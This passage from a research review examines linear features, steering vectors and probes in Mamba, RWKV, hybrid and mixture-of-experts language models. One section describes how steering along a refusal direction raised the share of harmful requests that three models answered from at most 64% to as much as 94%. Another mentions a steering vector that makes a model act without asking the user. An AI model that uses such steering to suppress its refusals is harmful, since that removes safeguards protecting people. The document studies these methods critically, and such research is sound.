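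Yap also concludes that all five vectors mainly control one general tendency to act independently, but this result comes partly from how Yap measured autonomy. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a vector that stops the model from using any tools also appears to increase autonomy. Even at its best setting, the risk vector left 70% of runs without a tool call, compared with 38% without steering. Yap did not compare the vectors with a random vector of the same size or a difference-in-means vector, so it is hard to tell how much the autoencoder and the probes contributed.

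In a final test, Yap added the autonomy vector only while the model was generating text, not while it processed the prompt, and the effect disappeared. Yap takes this as evidence that prompt processing determines the model's later behavior and that the recurrent state carries this information into generation. But the attention layers also keep keys and values from the prompt, which could carry the information just as well. One could test which carries it by steering the model only during the prompt, then replacing either the recurrent states or the keys and values with those from an unsteered run before generation starts.

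## Whether Mamba, RWKV and transformers learn the same features

Mamba and a transformer could both have linear features without having the same ones. For example, one might have a direction for legal language that the other lacks. Most of the probing and steering experiments can't show how much the features overlap, because the researchers looked only for a few concepts they had chosen in advance. A fuller comparison requires collecting features from each model separately and then matching the two collections.

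Two models trained separately use different coordinates, so their feature directions can't be compared number by number. Researchers instead count two features as the same if they are active on the same text, or if a mapping between the two activation spaces turns one into the other.

### Matching features by their activity

Wang and colleagues matched features between the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on one million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature was active at each token.

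For each Pythia feature i, they looked for the Mamba feature with the most similar activity, in any layer:

ρ_i = max_j mean[(p_i − p̄_i)(m_j − m̄_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here p_i and m_j are the strengths of Pythia feature i and Mamba feature j at a token, p̄_i and m̄_j are their averages, and σ_i and σ_j are their standard deviations. The fraction is the Pearson correlation over all tokens. It is 1 if the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

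The average of ρ_i over Pythia's features was 0.74. This number is hard to interpret alone, because training an autoencoder involves chance, and so does training a language model. Wang and colleagues measured both effects by matching the same Pythia features against two other sets:

| Matched against | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia, new autoencoders | Random seed of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
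| Another Pythia | Also the model's starting weights and the order of its training data | 0.76 |
| Mamba | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

Even in the same model, a retrained autoencoder finds features that correlate with the old ones at only 0.81 on average. The average falls to 0.76 between two Pythia models and to 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. The 0.02 difference between these two is the best estimate of the architecture's effect, since the other causes of mismatch lower both numbers. If the features of the two Pythia models had correlated at 0.95, the same 0.74 for Mamba would have been evidence that the architectures learn rather different features.

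Individual features vary around the average. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as in the second Pythia. For 90%, the difference lay between −0.22 and 0.14, so some features have a clearly worse match in Mamba.

The true gap may also be slightly larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search covered 589,824 features in Mamba but only 294,912 in the second Pythia, and a larger pool makes a good match more likely. Only one reseeded Pythia was tested, and another might have scored 0.74 or 0.78, which would greatly change a gap this small.

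By contrast, when Wang and colleagues matched individual neurons in Pythia's feed-forward networks with their nearest equivalents in Mamba, the correlations were close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur even between transformers trained from different random seeds. Mamba and Pythia therefore share features that are spread over many entries of a vector, but not the meanings of single entries.

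The same experiment on RWKV-169M gave similar results with slightly lower correlations. Wang and colleagues suggest the autoencoders' training may explain the difference, and they do not claim that Mamba is more like a transformer than RWKV is.

### Simple features match best

More than 30% of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Most of the near-perfect matches that Wang and colleagues inspected are active on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler tended to have better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia.

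A match on a single-token feature is not very informative. Every language model gives each token its own vector at the input, so an autoencoder could probably find such features in a model that had learned almost nothing. Wang and colleagues did not match Pythia against an untrained model, which would have measured how much of the 0.74 comes from these easy matches. The gap of 0.02 is mostly unaffected, because easy matches also raise the second Pythia's score.

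For more complex features, the best correlation is usually between 0.3 and 0.8, although the two features often have the same theme. Suppose two features are active only on the first two tokens of a ten-token text, one with strengths of 4 and 1 and the other with strengths of 1 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.38. A middling score can therefore mean that both models have the concept but differ in which examples activate it most strongly. Most features with a best correlation below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning and may be noise from the autoencoder.

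Matching features also tend to lie at the same relative depth. The best match for a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers is usually near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Matching from Mamba to Pythia deviates slightly from this pattern, since Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three. Mamba apparently uses more of its layers for simple features.

### Mamba stores a token one position late

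Two models with similar features could still compute with them differently, so Wang and colleagues looked at how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A and B in a row and A appears again later, a language model usually predicts B. In transformers, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head uses this copy to find B.

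To find the equivalent in Mamba, they ran the model on random sequences of this kind and on copies with a different token in place of B. They then copied activations one at a time from the altered run into the original and measured how much the score for B fell. Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. Replacing any other layer's state lowered it by at most 2.2 points.

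The next experiment replaced the input to that state at one position at a time. Only replacing it at the position after B had a large effect, lowering the score by 9 to 17 points. Replacing it at B did almost nothing. Before the convolution, the information was at A and at B, as expected. The convolution combines each token with the three before it, so at the position after B it can pass on A and B together, and the layer writes the pair to its state there.

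Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off-by-one" and found it again in a second task. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to", Mamba wrote each name to its state one token late. The convolution allows this delay but does not require it, because it also receives the current token and could write it to the state immediately. Wang and colleagues do not know why Mamba delays writing the names. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) also treats the convolution as the main difference between Mamba and a transformer, because the recurrent memory receives only tokens that the convolution has already mixed.

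So the two architectures solve the task in much the same way, by storing a pair of neighbouring tokens and using the first to look up the second. But anyone reading or editing a token in Mamba's memory may have to do so one position later. The delay could also affect feature matching, which compares activity at the same token, so a Mamba feature and its Pythia counterpart score badly if the Mamba feature activates one token later. The good average match suggests that such delays are uncommon in the residual stream, though Wang and colleagues did not test this with shifted positions.

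### The claim that 99.98% of features agree

A newer study reports much stronger agreement. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj and colleagues compared one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one middle layer of Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored how strong each activation was and recorded only whether it was above zero. For each Mamba feature they then found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard overlap:

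J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

They call a Mamba feature aligned if its best overlap exceeds 0.35. By this rule, 12,285 of the 12,288 features are aligned, or 99.98%.

But the best overlaps lie between 0.234 and 0.412, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing this range. A cut-off of 0.42 would have made the result 0%, and one of 0.23 would have made it 100%. The overlaps are also fairly low. If two features are active equally often, even the highest overlap, 0.412, means only 58% of the tokens that activate one also activate the other.

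Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are active, so it is unclear whether the overlaps are even better than chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens have an expected overlap of about 0.005, so 0.35 would be far above chance. If each is active on 55% of tokens, the expected overlap is 0.38, which already counts as aligned. A Pythia feature that is active on every token would have an overlap of 0.40 with any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens, whatever the Mamba feature represents. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no random baseline and that their categories only describe the observed range.

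Counting every activation above zero also distorts the overlap. Suppose one feature has a strength of 4 on the first of ten tokens and 0.1 on the next five, while another has a strength of 4 on the first token only. Their correlation is 0.999, but their overlap is just 0.17. Overlap is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and the low values aren't evidence that Mamba and Pythia learn different features, either.

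Three features fall below the cut-off. The one with the lowest overlap is active on slashes in web addresses, and another is active on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba needs such markers to reset its memory, but they did not test this. The third is the Mamba feature that mixes web addresses, timestamps and hyphens. Its closest match in Pythia is active only on line breaks after timestamps. Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, so the mixing may only mean that the smaller autoencoder had to combine patterns that the larger one could separate.

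Using autoencoders of different sizes can greatly change the results of a comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) first counted 283 features that track market conditions in a small Mamba and 170 in a transformer, but withdraws those numbers for this reason. When both autoencoders had 1,024 features, the counts were 115 for the Mamba and 20 for the transformer.

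### What matching activity leaves open

Two features can match perfectly in when they are active yet affect their models' predictions differently. For example, both models might have a feature for an open quotation mark, but it might raise the score of the closing mark in one model and have no effect on the later layers in the other. Testing whether matched features have the same effect would require removing or strengthening each one in its own model and comparing how the predictions change. Wang and colleagues intervened only on the layers' states and inputs, not on the matched features.

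Autoencoders can also find only directions, so they would miss or split up anything that one of the models stored the way the small GRU stores its tokens. Good matches therefore show that the linear parts of the two models are similar, but not how large those parts are.

Both studies compared only the residual stream, so they also leave out Mamba's recurrent state. Wang and Reid found that earlier items in a text can stay readable in the state while their visibility in the residual stream changes, so two models could match well in the residual stream and still differ in what they store about earlier text. A study that matched features in the state would need more stable features than the WriteSAE autoencoders found in memory matrices.

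A crosscoder is a single sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so their features don't have to be matched afterwards. Each feature has an output direction in both models, and if one of these directions is close to zero, the feature belongs to only one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one. It explained about 87% of the variance and found far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense model. The paper does not establish what these features mean. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. All of these are transformers, and there seems to be no published crosscoder for a transformer and a recurrent model.

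### Connecting a transformer to RWKV

If two models arrange information in similar ways, a simple map should translate the activations of one into those of the other. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, tested this on versions of RWKV-4 and Pythia with about seven billion parameters each. To make translation easier, they chose models with the same tokenizer, the same number of layers (32) and vectors of the same length.

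An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) predicted 49% of the variance in Pythia's activations from RWKV's, and 54% in the other direction. A small nonlinear network, called the adapter, reached 56% and 58%. When Kotama and colleagues paired the adapter's activations with those of random other tokens, its predictions were worse than guessing the average. The match therefore depends on the individual token, not just on a general similarity between the two spaces.

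They then ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations once, and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the result. The table gives accuracy on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing would score about 25%. On its own, Pythia scores 65.3% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% on SciQ, and RWKV scores 61.8% and 67.0%.

| Layers used | ARC-Easy, adapter | ARC-Easy, affine map | SciQ, adapter | SciQ, affine map |
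|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Pythia, then 27 RWKV | 62.2% | 60.2% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| 17 Pythia, then 15 RWKV | 57.5% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| 25 Pythia, then 7 RWKV | 59.6% | 59.2% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| 5 RWKV, then 27 Pythia | 59.6% | 41.9% | 70.9% | 47.5% |
| 17 RWKV, then 15 Pythia | 48.6% | 34.8% | 54.5% | 35.9% |

The affine map from Pythia to RWKV does about as well as the adapter. The most interesting case is the switch after 17 layers of Pythia. After five layers, Pythia may have passed on little more than the recent words, and RWKV does most of the computation. After 25 layers, Pythia has nearly finished, and applying its own unembedding at that point works about as well as continuing in RWKV. After 17 layers, applying Pythia's unembedding reaches only 40.6% on ARC-Easy and 50.1% on SciQ, so the RWKV layers add a good deal to the activations they receive through the affine map.

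In the other direction, the affine map performs much worse than the adapter. The two were trained on different data and with different objectives, so Kotama and colleagues do not conclude that this direction needs a nonlinear map.

Kotama and colleagues' combined models also work poorly on text unlike the adapter's training data. On Wikipedia, the model with five Pythia layers has a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowers this to 21.7, which suggests that the translation depends partly on the kind of text. Kotama and colleagues also cite Smith and colleagues, who connected networks trained on completely different data, such as images and birdsong. A working connection therefore does not prove that two models represent the same information. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Kotama and colleagues found no special match between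 layers at the same depth, because a linear map could predict almost any layer of one model from almost any layer of the other.

### Transferring probes and steering vectors

A more direct test takes the direction for a known concept from one model and uses it in another. Most such transfers have been between transformers of the same family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used affine maps to steer large models with vectors from smaller ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) did the same within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, with a map fitted only to their unembedding vectors. Results can be uneven even between related models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that change the language of the answer transferred well from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B for some languages and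 hardly at all for others.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. The first two are dense transformers and the third, according to Qwen's model card, is a hybrid, so its transfers cross from one architecture to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted an affine map in each direction on neutral text without concept labels:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b and h_A ≈ N h_B + c

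A steering vector δ is a change in the activation, so the constant cancels and the vector becomes M δ in model B. A probe w has to give similar scores in both models, and substituting the second map shows how to translate it:

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B + constant

The translated probe is therefore Nᵀ w. The distinction matters in practice, because probes translated with M instead were close to useless in Gemma.

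The next table compares each transferred direction with the receiving model's own direction. For probes, it gives the share of the own direction's AUROC above 0.5 that the transferred direction keeps. For steering, it gives the share of the effect that the transferred direction keeps, using the difference in means for both directions and comparing them at an equal side effect.

| | Between Llama and Gemma | To or from Qwen |
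|---|---|---|
| Probe, truthfulness | 89–91% | 81–89% |
| Probe, sentiment | 86–91% | 89–91% |
| Steering, truthfulness | 44–62% | 53–69% |
| Steering, sentiment | 70–72% | 65–93% |

Transfers to and from the hybrid worked about as well as transfers between the two transformers. With only three models, the effect of architecture can't be separated from other differences between them, and Gemma's unusual difference in means affects every pair that includes it. Qwen also has attention layers, so the result does not extend to purely recurrent models. No one seems to have published a transfer of a labelled concept direction between a transformer and Mamba or RWKV. Linear maps have, however, transferred information about which word a question names between the recurrent layers of two hybrids.

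Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. Part of this lead arises because the probes were scored with AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. On a scale without an upper limit, probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and led in nine combinations. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which explained only 13 to 47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

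In most cases the transferred steering vector pointed roughly the same way as the receiving model's own. The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma. Their cosine similarities with Gemma's own vector were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's difference in means lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the transferred vectors probably avoid these. A steering vector can therefore work in a second model without matching the direction found in that model.

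## Concept directions in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers can probe and steer the residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model as they do in a dense transformer, but the same concept there may come from different experts. Adding a steering vector can also change which experts process a token, which cannot happen in a dense model.

### Three places for a concept

With shared experts included, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer for a token with activation x is

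y = x + S(x) + Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

Here S(x) is the output of the shared experts, and the sum is over the experts the router chooses, with each output E_i(x) weighted by g_i(x). *MASCing* (2026) lists DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat among the models with shared experts, while Mixtral has none. In the simplest design, the router scores expert i as r_i · x, where r_i is a learned vector for that expert.

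A concept could lie along a direction in the residual stream, regardless of which experts ran. It could also lie along a direction in one expert's output, or determine which experts the router chooses.

These possibilities are hard to separate, because a difference in routing can create a direction in the residual stream. Suppose a layer uses one expert per token, and expert 1 always outputs (2, 0) while expert 2 always outputs (0, 2). The router sends 80% of the tokens in positive reviews to expert 1, but only 30% of those in negative reviews. The average output is then (1.6, 0.4) for positive reviews and (0.6, 1.4) for negative ones. The difference in means, (1, −1), is a sentiment direction that comes entirely from routing, since neither expert responds to sentiment.

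Routing in turn depends on directions already present in the token's hidden state x. If the router chooses expert i over expert j, then r_i · x is larger than r_j · x, so (r_i − r_j) · x is positive. The vector r_i − r_j is in effect a linear probe learned during training. Each choice between two experts is therefore linear in x, though a concept that the router spreads over many experts need not be represented linearly.

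### How an added vector switches experts

Adding a vector v to the activation changes the score of expert i by r_i · v. As v grows, the scores change smoothly, but the choice of experts changes in jumps.

Suppose a layer has two experts with router vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and uses one expert per token. For the activation (1.0, 0.8), the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, so the router selects expert 1. Adding the vector (0, 0.5) gives the activation (1.0, 1.3), and the router selects expert 2. The switch happens at two fifths of the vector's full strength, when both scores are 1.0, and above that strength a different network processes the token. If the layer instead used both experts and weighted them with a softmax, the weight of expert 1 would fall smoothly from 0.55 to 0.43.

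Most real layers use several experts out of many. A switch happens when the score of a new expert, b, overtakes that of the weakest chosen expert, a. At that moment both have the same score and so the same weight g, and the output jumps by

g (E_b(x) − E_a(x))

The jump is small if the weakest expert has little weight or if the two experts output similar vectors, and large if the router divides the weight evenly among experts that output different vectors.

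A vector that raises all the router's scores by the same amount leaves the choice of experts unchanged. There are many such vectors, since a layer with 32 experts has only 32 router vectors in a space that usually has thousands of dimensions. A researcher could therefore remove the part of a steering vector that affects one router and keep the rest. But the router in every later layer also receives the altered stream. *RARE* (2026) is about decoupling steering from routing, and *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) is about causal interventions on the experts that a token passes through.

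### Steering with one expert or the whole layer

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that steering works despite these switches, which could in principle make it too erratic to be useful. They tested Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct. They ran each model with no system prompt, a short safety instruction or longer guidelines. In all nine combinations of model and prompt, steering substantially raised the share of harmful requests the model answered, which was between 0 and 64% without steering and between 66 and 94% with it.

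The router in GPT-OSS uses four of 32 experts for each token, and the strongest of the four has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the weakest. Swapping one expert therefore replaces about a quarter of their combined output, which makes it more surprising that the steering still works.

To find out where the direction acts, Marbut and colleagues computed further differences in means, each from the output of a single expert. They searched only among experts that the router had used at clearly different rates for harmful and harmless prompts. With no further restriction on location, one expert recovered 78% of the full vector's effect on average. The average was 54% when the expert had to be in the layer where the full vector had worked best and the vector had to come from the same token position.

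Both percentages also overstate the effect, because they compare the final shares of answered requests rather than the changes in those shares. Without a system prompt, Mixtral answered 46% of the requests unsteered and 92% with the full vector, so an intervention that did nothing would have "recovered" 50%. Across the nine settings, the average would be 27%. The next table shows how much of the increase one expert accounts for, calculated from the published results and averaged over the three system prompts.

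| Model | One expert, free location | One expert, fixed location |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | −4% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 93% |
| Average | 73% | 45% |

The averages fall only slightly, but the models differ greatly. In OLMoE, one expert in the right layer has almost the same effect as the full vector. In Mixtral, the expert chosen in that layer has no effect, although a single expert elsewhere works fairly well. In OLMoE, the fixed location can do better than the freely chosen one because the free search excluded experts with similar routing rates.

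The full vector contains everything in the residual stream, including what attention and all earlier layers have added. When Marbut and colleagues used the vectors of all the active experts in Mixtral's fixed layer, they still obtained only about a fifth of the increase. Most of Mixtral's refusal direction at that layer therefore probably comes from outside those experts. Fixed-layer experts also recovered less of the effect with a safety-related system prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries the prompt's instructions while the experts hold what the model learned in training, but they did not test attention separately.

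One weakness of the method is that it computes each expert's vector from all the prompts, including tokens that the router would have sent to other experts. The vector therefore shows what an expert can output, which may differ from what it normally contributes.

Steering with the experts that the router selects more on harmful prompts works poorly. Across the nine settings, the correlation between an expert's routing difference and its steering score ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Experts with a large routing difference steered better than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral with a system prompt, the random experts did better on average. Marbut and colleagues suggest that some experts detect harmful content and others produce the refusal, as Lai and colleagues had proposed earlier. The router may then use the concept in a different place from where the vector that changes the answer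 acts.

Steering also works for traits unrelated to refusal. Yap's autonomy vector changed the behaviour of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has both experts and recurrent layers. This doesn't show whether the experts produced the trait.

### Experts that write one direction

An expert in Mixtral is a complete feed-forward network and can write along many directions. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a model whose experts can each write along only one. Its experts have the form

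E_i(x) = SiLU(a_i · x) b_i

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The expert reads the activation along a_i and writes a multiple of b_i. If b_i corresponds to a concept, the expert's output is a concept direction that the model itself has learned, with no probe or autoencoder involved.

The router is also unusual in that it maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space where every expert has a position. It then chooses the experts whose positions have the highest cosine similarity with the token's. Researchers can therefore tell from the experts' positions alone which ones are likely to process similar tokens.

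The model is very different from deployed ones. It has 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the router, and eight layers with 1,024 tiny experts each. Mixtral has billions of parameters and eight large experts per layer. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained their model only on Wikipedia articles, and they do not claim that their results extend to models like Mixtral.

Ternovtsii and Bilak interpreted each expert by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding and looking at the ten words with the highest scores. One expert's list included London, Paris, Berlin and Rome, and another's included "before", "after" and "prior". About 15% of the 8,192 experts had lists that fit a single category. Another 65% were moderately mixed, and most of the others changed one kind of word into another or collected very common tokens. The paper calls the experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that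 each has one meaning, but the construction guarantees only that each has one output direction. The paper's count shows that one direction often has several meanings.

They then rewrote the output vector of an expert for geographic words. On prompts about geography, this cut the probability of geographic words by 45.8%, with no change on control prompts. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, since the intervention changes something the model normally does. More than half of the probability remained, so this expert is not the only source of geographic words.

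The lack of change on the control prompts is less impressive, because rewriting an expert can't affect the output if the router doesn't choose that expert for the prompt. One version of the model uses 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so it skips almost 99% of them for a typical token. A stricter control would rewrite a different expert that the router chooses on the geographic prompts, and check whether geographic words stay as likely as before.

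The same problem affects a test in which Ternovtsii and Bilak prevented the router from choosing certain experts. Blocking an expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Blocking random experts changed nothing, probably because the router would not have chosen them anyway. Blocking the experts for numbers and for words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, which Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute to how rarely the router used them on the test prompts. Blocking may have a smaller effect than rewriting because the router replaces a blocked expert with the next-best one, but still uses a rewritten expert, which produces the wrong output.

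They also steered the router by moving a token's position towards that of a chosen expert. Steering towards the expert for time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. On prompts about time, their probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49, which gives a better idea of the size of the effect because the percentages are largest where a time word was very unlikely to begin with. Steering towards an expert for negative emotional states raised the probability of words such as "upset" and "exhausted" by 71%.

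Two such interventions interfere if both experts are in the same layer. When Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered towards a geographic expert in the same layer, the increase for time words fell from 567% to 41%. With a number expert in a different layer, the increase was still 513%. Steering a router changes the ranking of all the experts in its layer, and the router selects only the few ranked highest, so steering towards one expert can displace another. Vectors added to the residual stream do not displace each other at the point where they are added, because the stream sums them.

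A conventional linear router allowed similar steering, but researchers first have to run suitable prompts to see which experts it selects. The geometric design lets them find the relevant experts directly from the experts' positions.

### Language in the choice of experts

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* provides evidence that routing in a large open model carries a concept, in this case the language of the text. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded how often each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes tokens from different languages. Tokens from related languages, or from languages with similar scripts, tend to go to the same experts. This overlap is largest in the middle layers and smaller in the early and late ones.

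To find experts that belong mainly to one language, they computed

W_i = p_i / (sum of p_i over all languages)

Here p_i is the share of the language's tokens that the router sends to expert i. If the router sends 30% of Bengali tokens to an expert, and the expert's shares for all the other languages add up to 10%, then W is 0.75 for Bengali. An expert counts as exclusive to a language if its W for that language is above a threshold.

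Chen and colleagues then stopped the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and gave the model maths problems in that language. The table shows averages over eight languages.

| Layers with blocked experts | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking early experts made the model misunderstand the question, especially in Swahili, where accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking late experts mainly changed the language of the answer. When the late French experts were blocked, the model kept to French in 3.6% of cases, down from 88.0%, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%. Blocking the late experts of other languages made almost no difference. The model therefore needs some late experts to write in a particular language, but not to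 reason.

The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because these layers have the fewest exclusive experts, so blocking those experts removes less of the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work largely independently of language. Blocking the same number of experts at every depth would test that conclusion more directly.

They also tried to improve the model's performance by steering its middle-layer routers towards experts that it uses for English or Chinese. For each of these experts, they changed the router score s_i to

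s′_i = s_i + λ W_i |s_i|

where λ sets the strength and W_i is now the expert's value for English or Chinese. With λ = 0.2 and W_i = 0.5, for example, a score of 2 becomes 2.2 and a score of −2 becomes −1.8.

Steering towards English raised average accuracy on another set of maths problems from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards Chinese raised it to 81.5%. The scores for individual languages are all multiples of 0.8%, which suggests that there were 125 questions per language, so a gain of 0.8 points is probably one question. On that basis, steering towards English gained nine questions in Swahili and five in the other five languages combined. Steering towards Chinese gained a net five questions across all six languages. Apart from the Swahili result, these improvements could easily be due to chance.

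This kind of router steering differs from adding a concept direction because Chen and colleagues' adjustment to each score depends on the score itself, so it varies from token to token. Adding a fixed amount to each score would be equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the router's input alone, provided the router vectors are linearly independent. The blocking experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how the model represents language. It shows that the model uses the choice of experts to control its output language, but not whether a language vector added to the residual stream would work through those same experts. Researchers could test that by adding such a vector while forcing the model to keep its original choice of experts.

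### Whether experts have fewer overlapping features

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up part of the others. A mixture-of-experts layer might need less overlap, since each expert processes only some of the tokens.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea in toy models that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They measured what share of a dimension each feature has to itself:

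D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here w_i is the direction of feature i, ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has D = 1. If two features of equal length point in opposite directions along a single dimension, each has D = 1/2.

In one comparison of toy models, a dense model with six dimensions represented about ten of 20 features. A model with three experts of two dimensions each, with one expert active at a time, represented about eight. Features in different experts could not interfere because those experts never ran together. Among larger models of equal total size, those with more experts represented fewer features per dimension and so had less superposition. The dense models reconstructed the features more accurately, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This may be because features that occur together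 can belong to experts that can't run together.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) provide the main evidence in favour from real language models. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of code and LaTeX commands. For each concept, they selected the k neurons (entries of the hidden vector inside a feed-forward network) whose mean activations differed most between inputs with and without the concept, then trained a linear probe on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough for an accurate probe, that neuron is probably dedicated to the concept.

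One neuron often worked almost as well as 64 in the mixture-of-experts models, but not in the dense ones. OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters for each token. The results were cleaner in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (6%), than in Mixtral (25%), although these models also differ in their training.

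The comparison favours the experts, however. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, so they had far more separate networks to choose from than in a dense model. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. The original samples were balanced between tokens with and without the concept, but the router may have sent an expert mostly tokens with it. This matters because they scored the probes with F1, which penalises false alarms and misses. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after routing, some of the neurons' apparent clarity could result from how the router selected tokens.

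Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to describe what whole experts do. A second language model could usually use the descriptions to recognise text on which the expert was active. Many experts had narrow functions, such as closing LaTeX brackets or continuing abbreviations from role-playing games. In a further test of 30 experts in OLMoE, the matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so an expert needs to do little more than be active to rank in the top eight. The test is therefore better evidence that the descriptions capture when experts are active than that they capture what the experts output.

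Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, obtained a less favourable result. They trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code, and examined the output of each feed-forward layer just before it joins the residual stream. A language model described each coordinate, or single entry of that output, from passages where its value was high. It then judged how well the description fitted new passages. To correct for vague descriptions that fit everything, Mankash and colleagues calculated

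specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the score of the right description and q the score of a description taken from another coordinate.

The mixture-of-experts model scored 0.268 and the dense model 0.375. In the mixture-of-experts model, descriptions fitted their own coordinates well (r = 0.630), but descriptions of other coordinates fitted almost as well (q = 0.495). After a random rotation of the activation space, which replaces each coordinate with an arbitrary direction, the scores were 0.289 and 0.375. The coordinates were therefore no easier to describe than arbitrary directions in either model. The test covered only one model of each kind, and the mixture-of-experts model had 768 tiny experts per layer, unlike most deployed designs.

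These results are compatible with those of Herbst and colleagues because the two studies took measurements in different places. For example, one expert might have a neuron that is active only on French and writes (1, 1), while another has a neuron that is active only on legal text and writes (1, −1). Each neuron has a single meaning, and the two output directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. But the first coordinate of the output rises for both French and legal text, so no single description fits it. Whether each neuron has a single meaning, whether the output directions overlap, and whether each coordinate has a single meaning are therefore separate questions, and neither study measured the overlap.

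The distinction matters for concept directions because a probe or a difference in means can find a direction at any angle to the coordinate axes. A low readability score therefore doesn't prevent steering.

Mankash and colleagues also trained a modified design in which each expert writes only to its own coordinate. Its specificity was 0.523, higher than the dense model's and close to the 0.489 of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's output. It predicted text less well than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, with a loss of 2.417 compared with 2.220, but the ordinary model had about a third more parameters.

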